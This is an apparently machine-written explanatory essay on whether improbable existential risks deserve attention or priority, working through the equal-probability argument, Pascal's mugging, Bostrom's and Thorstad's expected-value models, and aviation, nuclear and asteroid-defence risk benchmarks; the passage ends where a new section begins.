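# Do low-probability existential risks deserve priority? The argument from equal probability

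## What does the equal-probability argument say?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the existential risks people have described are very improbable, and philosophers disagree about whether the improbable ones deserve any attention. One common argument that they do compares an unlikely catastrophe that people already guard against with a second that is at least as likely and as terrible, but that they ignore.

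Take an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity. Beside it put an accident in which self-replicating machines the size of bacteria escape and eat up the living world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, lists this accident under its popular name, "gray goo". Suppose that each catastrophe has one chance in a million of happening this century. For the asteroid, that is at the upper end of the range in Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. For the machines it is pure supposition. Astronomers have looked for dangerous asteroids for decades, and most people are probably glad of it. Suppose that nobody does anything about the machines. The argument then goes as follows:

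1. The asteroid risk rightly gets attention.
2. The risk from the machines has the same probability and the same stakes.
3. Nothing else that bears on whether a risk deserves attention differs between the two.
4. So the risk from the machines should get attention too.

The general rule behind these steps, the equal-probability test, is that a risk should be included if another risk of the same probability and stakes is already rightly included. Including a risk means weighing it at all, rather than dismissing it because it is improbable.

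The names "equal-probability argument" and "equal-probability test" describe a pattern of reasoning that several authors use, with different precedents in the first premise. Neither name is an established technical term. Lewis uses asteroids, among other examples, and adds that he would continue his own work on existential risk even if the other risks turned out to be as unlikely as an asteroid impact. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, starts from voting, where a single ballot has a tiny chance of deciding the result. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, compares a hypothetical collider experiment with experiments that test whether our world is a computer simulation.

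### The terms in the premises

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Second, some outcomes that people survive would be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. She therefore considers definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event that is close to as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

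That wording sets a minimum, and two events that meet it can still differ greatly in how much they would destroy. Calling two risks "existential" therefore does not make premise 2 true of them. For premise 2 to hold, the two risks must have the same stakes, meaning the amount of value that would be lost if the catastrophe happened.

The probabilities in the argument are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that need not rest on observed frequencies. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which raised some concern at the time that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because people who could not yet rule it out had to decide based on what they knew. The "one in a million" figures for the asteroid and the machines are also credences. Astronomers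 can support the asteroid figure with a record of past impacts, while the machine figure may be little better than a guess. Whether that difference matters is a question for premise 3.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs one dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, or fifty cents. Declining to play has an expected value of zero, so a person who cares only about expected money should play. The same calculation applies to disasters. If an impact would kill eight billion people and has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

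Very different risks can have the same expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives one expected death, and so does one certain death. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes the decision theorist Ralph Keeney's definition, under which the gamble is more catastrophic and a society averse to catastrophe would worry about it more. The equal-probability argument does not depend on whether the gamble is worse, because it compares risks with equal probabilities and equal stakes, so it never has to weigh a lower probability against higher stakes.

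Any rule that judges a risk only by its probability and stakes must treat the asteroid and the machines alike, even if it does not require maximising expected value. For example, someone who treats every probability below one in a hundred thousand as zero will ignore both risks. She can accept premise 3 but must reject premise 1. Rejecting expected value is therefore not enough to justify prioritising the asteroid but not the machines. The justification must rest on some difference between them other than probability and stakes.

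### Running the argument backwards

Premises 2 and 3 by themselves establish only that the two risks stand or fall together, and premise 1 settles which. Someone who finds the machines absurd can start from the other end:

1. The risk from the machines is too far-fetched to deserve attention.
2. The asteroid risk has the same probability and the same stakes.
3. Nothing else that bears on whether a risk deserves attention differs between the two.
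4. So the asteroid risk does not deserve attention either.

Both versions are valid. To choose between them, a person has to decide whether she is surer that searching for asteroids is sensible or that worrying about the machines is silly. The fact that governments pay for the searches is only weak support for them, since governments also pay for foolish things, so the word "rightly" in the original premise 1 needs its own defence.

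Lewis concedes that asteroid impacts may be so unlikely that the people who work on them should put their efforts elsewhere. But he insists that the reason would have to be that somebody had multiplied the probabilities by the values and found a better use for the effort, not that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to include in the calculation. On that view, the asteroid programme might lose its funding because of the reversed argument, but both risks would still have been considered.

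The reversed argument also relies heavily on the word "absurd". Often, when people call a risk absurd, they mean that its probability is nowhere near one in a million. That is an objection to premise 2, and it gives no reason to dismiss the asteroid risk. The reversal works only against someone who accepts the probability and still finds the risk ridiculous, and it is then fair to ask whether the ridicule is a further reason to dismiss it. Bostrom faced this question when he ranked sudden extinction scenarios roughly by probability and put the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, straight after nuclear war. He granted that some readers would find this frivolous, but answered that such rankings should rest on reasons instead of untutored intuition, and that he had an argument for the simulation hypothesis which nobody had yet refuted. His defence differs from the equal-probability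 argument because it supports the probability directly and needs no precedent, but it shows why a feeling of absurdity is a weak starting point for the reversed version.

### Inclusion, some attention and priority

Supporters and critics of the argument often confuse three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the risk should be included among the things we weigh. A stronger conclusion is that it deserves some attention, meaning that somebody should spend time or money on it. The strongest is that it deserves priority, meaning that it should receive resources ahead of other uses.

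The equal-probability test bears directly only on inclusion. "Attention" in the numbered argument must mean only inclusion, or premise 3 becomes much harder to defend. Whether a risk should get money depends partly on whether anyone can do something about it, and two risks can have the same probability and stakes while only one has a known remedy. On Bostrom's account, a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can significantly change its probability. A committee could consistently include the risk from the machines, study it, find no useful precaution at any price, and spend nothing more.

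The distance to priority is greater still. Return to the 8,000 expected deaths, and suppose that a new telescope would halve the asteroid risk, while the best available precaution against the machines would cut their risk by one part in a thousand. The telescope prevents 4,000 expected deaths and the precaution prevents eight. If the two cost the same, the telescope does five hundred times as much good for the money, although the risks are exactly equal in probability and stakes. (The numbers are invented. The point is only that the test is silent about them.)

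Some authors do argue for priority, but they use further premises. Greaves summarizes the reasoning: the possible catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have a very high expected value, and if so, addressing them should plausibly be among our top priorities. This inference assumes that the stakes are that large and that somebody can bring about the reduction. Comparing a risk with asteroids doesn't establish either premise. Wiblin acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether work on existential risk has a very high expected value, and says that estimates of it need correcting for cognitive biases, among other things. He criticizes people who refuse to do the calculation at all.

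Distinguishing the three conclusions resolves much of the apparent disagreement. A critic may well be right that the world has more urgent problems than gray goo, but that is not an argument against including it.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The refusal to calculate usually comes with a comparison to one of two older arguments, both named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician.

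Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps towards belief. In the standard reconstruction, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who wagers for God gains an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. So as long as the person gives God's existence a positive probability, wagering for God has infinite expected value, wagering against has finite expected value, and a rational person must wager for God. Philosophers have generally thought the most important objection is that there are many possible gods. A rival deity who rewards different conduct would also offer an infinite prize, so the same reasoning would support wagering on that deity.

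Pascal's mugging uses a large finite payoff instead of an infinite one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds the equivalent of one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both has such powers and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He maximises expected value and sees no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

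Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a sequel, brings the story closer to existential risk. The mugger, now in a pub, asks for a pint and no longer claims magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic but minute credences that an everyday action could affect what becomes of humanity. If such considerations can justify a research programme, they might also justify buying a stranger a drink, which is an awkward implication.

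In Pascal's mugging, the mugger can answer any doubt by raising the prize, so his victim is vulnerable at any probability above zero. The equal-probability argument from asteroids to machines doesn't allow this, because the stakes must equal those of a risk already on the list. One in a million is also ten billion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger. Lewis can therefore hold that worries about mugging are out of place at one in a million and leave open whether something different applies at vastly smaller odds.

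The argument is more vulnerable to the symmetry objection, a relative of the many-gods problem. If the equal-probability test is a reason to take one improbable catastrophe seriously, it is also a reason to take seriously every other catastrophe of equal probability and stakes, including ones that seem absurd. Anyone who uses the test to justify concern about a favoured risk must therefore take the others seriously too, or explain what sets the favoured one apart.

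## Why would a small chance of extinction be a priority?

A risk that passes the equal-probability test is worth considering. People who think an improbable extinction should take priority over malaria or poverty usually argue from how much it would destroy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Parfit held that the second war would be many times worse, although the death tolls are almost the same, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would prevent all future generations from being born.

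The argument from stakes turns this thought into a claim about priorities:

1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
2. It would be a great loss if those lives never happened.
3. Extinction would prevent all of them.
4. Somebody can lower the probability of extinction, if only slightly.
5. The value of doing so is the size of the reduction multiplied by the value that extinction would destroy.
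6. Resources should go where their expected value is greatest.
7. So a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction can deserve resources ahead of a large and certain benefit to people alive today.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom put numbers on these steps in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) sets out Bostrom's starting scenario, which Bostrom considered conservative. In it, Earth has a population of one billion at any time for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. If only the eight billion people alive today counted, the same reduction would save 80 expected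 lives, so future people make up nearly all of the total.

Bostrom's larger figure is 10⁵² lives. Unlike the conservative scenario, it allows for the possibilities that people settle space and that minds can run as computer software. He gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but still concluded, in a passage quoted in *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019), that lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by as little as 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his inputs gives a larger number, 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰. The mismatch doesn't affect his argument, because both numbers are vastly greater than the number of people who have ever lived.

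The 1% is a smaller concession to sceptics than it looks, because taking two zeros off a number with fifty-two of them leaves it enormous. A sceptic's doubts would affect Bostrom's conclusion only if she were almost certain that the estimate is wrong. Tarsney thinks that even hardened utilitarians may find this troubling, because the same reasoning implies that they should give up doing a great deal of good now for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a sufficiently large payoff. Accepting such trades is called fanaticism, and a person can reject it while still caring about one-in-a-million chances, which are a hundred trillion times larger than the reduction in risk in Bostrom's example.

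### Parfit and Price on ignoring small chances

A simple way to resist step 5 is to say that some chances are too small to matter morally. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, counts this among five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. He starts with voting, as Wiblin later did. He assumes that a voter in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and that the population is two hundred million. Let B be the average net benefit to each American if the better candidate wins, and C the cost of casting the vote. The expected gain from voting is then (B × 200,000,000)/100,000,000 − C, or 2B − C, because the large population roughly cancels out the tiny chance. Voting is therefore worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half of what the vote costs.

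Parfit then considers the objection that it is irrational to think about such tiny chances. He grants that this may be true when only a few people could be affected, such as when an action has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But most of us don't think it would be irrational for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people, and Parfit agrees.

His second argument is about repetition. Suppose that each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there are a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each, the engineers run the risk 100,000 times a day and a million times in ten days. By then the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An engineer who dismissed each component's chance because it was below some threshold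 would soon face a catastrophe.

The argument from repetition gives us a reason to add small risks together before dismissing any of them, because many small chances can add up to a large one. A thousand separate extinction risks of one in a million would come to about one in a thousand. If the total is still tiny, the case for giving it priority has to rest on the argument from numbers. Parfit writes, "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." His example supports a weaker claim. An engineer who builds a reactor exposes other people to its dangers, and we may expect more care from her than from a bystander who could protect them against an asteroid. People can therefore agree with Parfit about the engineer without accepting that every tiny chance of a great loss counts in full.

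The philosopher Huw Price similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction from AI, but he presents the principle as a general rule of risk management. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in a hundred launches. Price thinks a technology that might kill eight billion people should meet a much stricter standard than a shuttle. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on what is acceptable.

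Price's principle implies that the bar should fall as the stakes rise, but it doesn't determine how fast. One natural answer is that it should fall in proportion, so that the expected loss at the bar stays the same. Suppose a flight carries 200 people and a serious accident kills all of them. At one accident in ten million flights, the expected loss is 1/50,000 of a death per flight. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, the same expected loss corresponds to a probability of 2.5 in a quadrillion. That is only 25 times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger, and counting future people would lower the bar further.

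Price concedes that the mugging objection is reasonable. He replies that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny anyway. The second point doesn't help with gray goo, at a probability of one in a million. The principle is still a good reason to include such a risk, but ranking it requires an estimate of the stakes.

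### A simple model of the stakes

In Bostrom's conservative calculation, preventing extinction adds ten million further centuries of human life. But if something else is likely to cause extinction soon afterward, preventing it today adds much less.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines this question with a model he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that humanity faces the same probability of existential catastrophe, r, in every century, and that every existential catastrophe causes human extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

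People get through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Every term contains the factor 1 − r, so we can take it outside:

V = (1 − r) × [v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …]

If S is the sum in the brackets, multiplying it by 1 − r removes its first term and leaves the rest unchanged, so S(1 − r) = S − v. This gives rS = v, so S = v/r. Therefore V = (1 − r) × v/r, where 1 − r is the probability of surviving this century and v/r is the value of the future, including this century, given that survival.

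Now suppose an action reduces this century's risk by an absolute amount d and leaves later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + d. The other factor, v/r, stays the same, so the action adds d × v/r. If the action instead removes a fraction f of this century's risk, then d = f × r, and it adds f × r × v/r = f × v.

The second result is more surprising because it does not depend on r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's work, that when the risk is high the future is probably short, and when it is low there is little risk to remove. Eliminating this century's risk adds only v, however long humanity might last.

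If somebody completely eliminates the one-in-a-million risk in the running example, d = 0.000001, and the value of doing so depends heavily on r, the total risk from all causes. An r of 0.2 is close to the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 that the median participant gave at an Oxford conference in 2008. An r of 0.001 is close to an upper estimate of the natural risk alone. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, reports an estimate, based on how long humans have already existed, that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year. At r = 0.2, the future beyond the danger is worth 5v, and eliminating the one-in-a-million risk adds five millionths of v. At r = 0.001, the future is worth 1,000v, and the same action adds one thousandth of v, 200 times as much. On Bostrom's conservative assumptions, it would add 10v, two million times as much as at r = 0.2.

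Making later centuries more valuable than this one raises all the results, but it raises them much more where the risk is low. This table applies the formulas in *High risk, low reward* to the same one-in-a-million reduction:

| Value of successive centuries | r = 0.2 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: v, v, v … | 0.000005v | 0.001v |
| Linear growth: v, 2v, 3v … | 0.000025v | 1v |
| Quadratic growth: v, 4v, 9v … | 0.000225v | about 2,000v |

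So people who think humanity is in great danger should place less value on removing any one small danger, unless they expect the overall danger to lessen. Thorstad points out that this reverses a common assumption, since people often cite high estimates of total risk to show how much existential risk matters.

A lasting reduction in risk would be worth more than one confined to this century, but not always much more. If each century has value v and extinction risk r, removing 10% of the risk in every future century would add v/r × 0.1/0.9 to the expected value of the future, which is five ninths of v when r = 0.2.

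The difference can affect spending decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level. Using one method, they put that risk at 1.6 to 80 in a million per century and the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. They assumed that a population of ten billion would otherwise last for a million years. Thorstad recalculates the cost by including other extinction risks and counting only the benefit within this century. A year of life then costs about $3,000 to $150,000 if the total risk is 1% per century, and about $60,000 to $3.1 million if it is 20%. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the lower estimates for a 1% risk would still pass their usual test. In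 that case, the programme could deserve some money but not priority over bed nets.

### Will the danger pass?

The model's most questionable assumption is that r never changes. Many people who think that existential risk is high also think that it will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the future may be long and safe.

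Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value, v, and has an 80% chance of surviving the next. That chance adds 0.8v for the next century and 0.8 × 999v for the safe future after it. The total is v + 0.8v + 0.8 × 999v, or about 801v, compared with 5v if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Under these assumptions, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk adds about 0.0008v, 160 times the earlier result.

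This depends on the danger passing quickly. If it lasts twenty centuries, people who survive the first have only about a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the future is worth about 19v. With fifty dangerous centuries, it is worth just over 5v. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One has to survive a weekend and should do a great deal to make it through. The other has to survive a year, will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has. The eventual level of risk matters too. If the risk settles at 1% per century after two dangerous centuries, the future is worth about 81v, about a tenth of its value at 0.1%.

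Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a quick and lasting fall in risk. One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail and tries to estimate how much particular improvements could achieve. For example, if all nations acted as one, they would consider everyone's deaths, not only those of their own citizens. But some nations already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so for them the problem would become at most twenty times as important. Thorstad thinks risk would have to fall by a far larger factor.

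The second reason is economic, and Thorstad considers it among the best. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its labour between consumption, which increases existential risk, and safety, which reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they put more labour into safety. Under a range of conditions, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that most of the risk that worries people comes from new technology, not from consumption, and that extra labour can't always reduce it. The proof also describes what a society should do, and actual societies may do much less, because each country would prefer to leave the work of protecting the world to the others.

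The third reason is space settlement, which would protect against asteroids because they are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and a few colonies on Mars would be poor protection against either.

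These objections show that nobody has given a good reason to expect a short time of perils, but not that one is very unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, challenges him on this point. It distinguishes risks that recur for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid impacts, from risks that people face once during a transition, which might include the arrival of superintelligent AI. Treating a one-off risk as though it returned every century exaggerates the long-run probability of extinction. A benign superintelligence might also remove other risks permanently, a possibility that Thorstad mentions but leaves aside. The author thinks a 5% or 10% credence in some development that secures our long-term survival would be reasonable.

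Even a credence that low changes the result a great deal. Suppose a person has a 90% credence that r will stay at 0.2 and a 10% credence that it is 0.001. She should average the values of the two futures, not the two risks, because a reduction in risk is worth more if the future is long. The average is 0.9 × 5v + 0.1 × 1,000v = 104.5v, more than twenty times the value of the pessimistic future. But when a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5%, the author could only say that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the average is about 10v, or double the pessimistic value. Thorstad's result therefore applies best to people who are almost certain that the danger will last, and the case for priority depends on a credence that nobody knows how to estimate precisely.

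### Why the model leaves equal risks equal

This reasoning applies equally to the asteroid and to gray goo. Suppose each has a probability p of killing everyone this century. In the simple model, eliminating either risk adds p × v/r, where v/r is the value that survivors of this century can expect, whichever catastrophe they avoided. If value grows or the danger passes, a different number replaces v/r, but it is still the same for both risks. So if gray goo hardly matters in Thorstad's model, neither does an equally probable asteroid, and optimistic assumptions that raise the value of asteroid searches raise the value of precautions against gray goo just as much.

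The model assumes that both catastrophes leave nothing of value behind. An asteroid that killed every human would probably spare some other species, whereas gray goo would consume them too. If other species matter in their own right, or if one of them might someday build a civilisation, then gray goo would be the greater loss at the same probability.

### Views on future people

Step 2 of the argument from stakes can also be disputed. On one view, often called neutrality, creating happy people does not in itself make the world better. If so, the absence of future generations is not the kind of loss Bostrom counts, and extinction is bad mainly because it harms people already alive. The asteroid's 8,000 expected deaths would still count, but the 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² future lives would not be counted as losses. Other philosophers would count the welfare of future people but give it less weight than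 our own. Even on these views, some precautions may be worth paying for, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify them.

Neutrality and discounting lower the stakes of both the asteroid and the machines. Harris describes a related view, the Asymmetry, on which creating miserable lives makes the world worse but creating happy lives doesn't make it better. Someone who counts happy and miserable lives alike might find extinction about as bad as a cruel worldwide dictatorship that never ends. On the Asymmetry, the happy lives that extinction prevents don't count as a loss, while the dictatorship adds new victims in every generation. The two risks could therefore have the same probability but very different stakes, even though Bostrom's definition groups them together.

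## Does society already act on risks this small?

The equal-probability argument requires a precedent as well as large stakes, and Lewis offers several. He was answering people who estimate the risk they work on at one in a thousand, or a little under 1%, and conclude that they must have fallen for Pascal's wager.

Lewis replies that people routinely reduce, mitigate or insure against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, and that we normally consider this prudent. He therefore proposes that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or higher by comparing it to Pascal's mugging. He considers this threshold very conservative. He thinks a one-in-ten-billion chance seems reasonably Pascalian and a one-in-a-hundred chance definitely does not, but he leaves open where the boundary lies between them.

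### Lewis's examples

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which Lewis converts to a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 on a typical flight. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator and plan before each take-off what to do if one stops. Fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. The latest that Lewis could find happened in the 1990s, and he calls one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound on their frequency. Each precaution removes only part of that small risk. A pilot who skipped the planning might well cope even if an engine failed, yet most people admire pilots who prepare for an emergency they will probably never face.

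Lewis makes the same point about buildings. He thinks that plausibly about one in a million structures collapses each year, or fewer, because designers, builders and inspectors all work to keep the rate low. One sloppy inspection doesn't guarantee a disaster, but we still praise thorough inspectors and don't laugh at them.

His next example is voting. He cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 100 million voters, that is between one in 100 million and one in ten million. If a chance below one in a million were never a reason to act, the hope of changing the result would not be a reason to vote in any election with more than ten million voters.

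Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" asteroid at one in a million to one in ten million per century. The chance is even lower now that astronomers have searched for the biggest asteroids and found none on course to hit us.

### Aviation and nuclear safety targets

The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, publishes figures that we can compare with Lewis's. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and one per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025. These accidents had all sorts of causes, so Lewis's bound of one in a million for engine failure alone is safe by a factor of more than five. (The rate is nearly twice the one in ten million that Price used, if by a serious accident he meant a fatal one.)

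Aircraft designers work with a much smaller number. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration asks manufacturers to show that each catastrophic failure condition has an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. "Catastrophic" here means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The figure comes from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all such faults together. They assumed there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion each. The FAA warns that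 the number is not a goal for the accident rate. Besides meeting it, manufacturers must show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe.

The figure of one in a million has also appeared in nuclear regulation, though mostly as a proposal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the targets that the commission and its advisers have considered. In 1976 the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed that a serious accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet, should have a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. In 1980 it suggested a goal of one in 10,000 for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a plant did much better, given the risks of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it also proposed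 a limit on the chance of a large release of radioactive material once the fuel had melted.

By 1996, the NRC's subsidiary goal for core damage was one in 10,000 per reactor-year. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives one in 100,000 per year as the American objective for a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC (1998) later reported that the commission had also proposed studying a guideline of one in a million for any large release, but that its staff concluded they could not develop it as it stood. The two working targets are ten to a hundred times as high as Lewis's threshold, and they apply to accidents far smaller than extinction.

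### Asteroid defence in 2026

Asteroids are the closest precedent, because a large one could kill everyone. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) starts from an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of one in 100 million per year. Such an impact would very probably cause mass extinctions, plausibly including our own. Kent allows a factor of ten for the chance that some people would survive, which puts the risk of human extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. Over a century that is between one in a million and one in ten million, the same range as Lewis's.

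Governments, however, mostly pay astronomers to find much smaller objects. A US law required NASA to discover 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million such objects for 150 years to estimate how often one hits the Earth. Three did. Since about 22,800 of these objects probably exist, that rate implies about nine impacts per 100,000 years. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three hits, and two other recent studies got four impacts per 100,000 years. The chance of such an impact in a century is therefore about 0.4% to 0.9%, at least four thousand times the chance of one that causes extinction. An asteroid 140 to 200 metres across might fall in the ocean and kill nobody, although one near the top of that range has a small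 chance of affecting a million people.

NASA missed its deadline by a wide margin. Nugent and colleagues cite estimates that 38% to 55% of the target asteroids had been discovered by 2023. But NASA has shown that deflection is possible. Its DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon, about 150 metres across, and changed the moon's orbital period by 33 minutes.

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. In January 2026 Congress raised the telescope's share to $300 million, about 1.2% of the $24.4 billion the same bill gave NASA, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). NASA expected to need only $81 million for planetary defence in 2028. At a House hearing that The Space Review covered, Representative Whitesides suggested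 it was reasonable to ask whether NASA should spend more on it.

This budget is weaker evidence for Lewis than it appears. The telescope is mainly for finding asteroids that could destroy a city or a region, so a government that cared only about those losses would still have a good reason to pay for it. Specialists do also consider the rare impacts with global effects, and Nugent and colleagues insist that nobody should ignore them or hide them in an average. But the budget might be much the same if everyone ignored these impacts, so we can't infer from it that society spends $300 million a year on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

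### Per flight, per year or per century

These probabilities have different units, and a danger can look rare or common depending on the unit. If engine failure caused one crash per million flights, there would have been about 39 such crashes in 2025, or one every nine or ten days. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour also looks less remote when we count all the hours flown. If the average flight lasts two hours, the world's airliners fly about 77 million hours a year, and a fault exactly at the limit would cause a disaster about once every 13 years. A hundred such faults would cause about eight a year.

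| Event | Probability | How often it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal airliner accident, any cause | 1 in 5.6 million per flight | About 7 a year at 2025 traffic |
| One catastrophic aircraft fault, at the design limit | 1 in a billion per flight hour | About once in 13 years |
| Building collapse | 1 in a million per building per year | Once a year among a million buildings |
| Damage to a reactor core, at the American goal | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Once a century among a hundred reactors |
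| Impact of an asteroid over 140 metres | 4 to 9 in 100,000 per year | Once in 11,000 to 25,000 years |
| Extinction by asteroid | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | Once in 100 million to a billion years, if it could recur |

Someone could therefore accept the rules for aircraft and buildings without accepting Lewis's conclusion. Airline regulators can expect to prevent several crashes in most years. People who guard against extinction by asteroid will almost certainly prevent nothing in their lifetimes, and their small chance of success can't average out over many repetitions, because extinction happens only once.

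Lewis could answer that this describes the regulator's position, not the pilot's. On any one flight, the pilot's briefing has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the plane, and we still want her to give it. He accepts that a risk grows or shrinks with the period or number of people we choose to count, which is a problem for any rule that ignores small chances. He suggests that his threshold should perhaps cover any risk that reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. The asteroid risk qualifies only under this looser threshold, because its chance of causing extinction reaches one in a million over a century but is at least a hundred times below that over a single year.

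When we compare the asteroid with the self-replicating machines, we must use the same period and count the same kind of event for both. Nugent and colleagues found that a 140-metre asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. As they explain, this compares an impact anywhere on the planet with an accident to one person. A reader who missed this might wrongly conclude that asteroids are more likely than lightning to hurt her.

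### The chance of making a difference

Lewis uses two kinds of small probability. The figure in the voting example is the chance that one person changes the result, while the asteroid figure is the chance that the catastrophe happens at all. The difference matters to anyone choosing a career.

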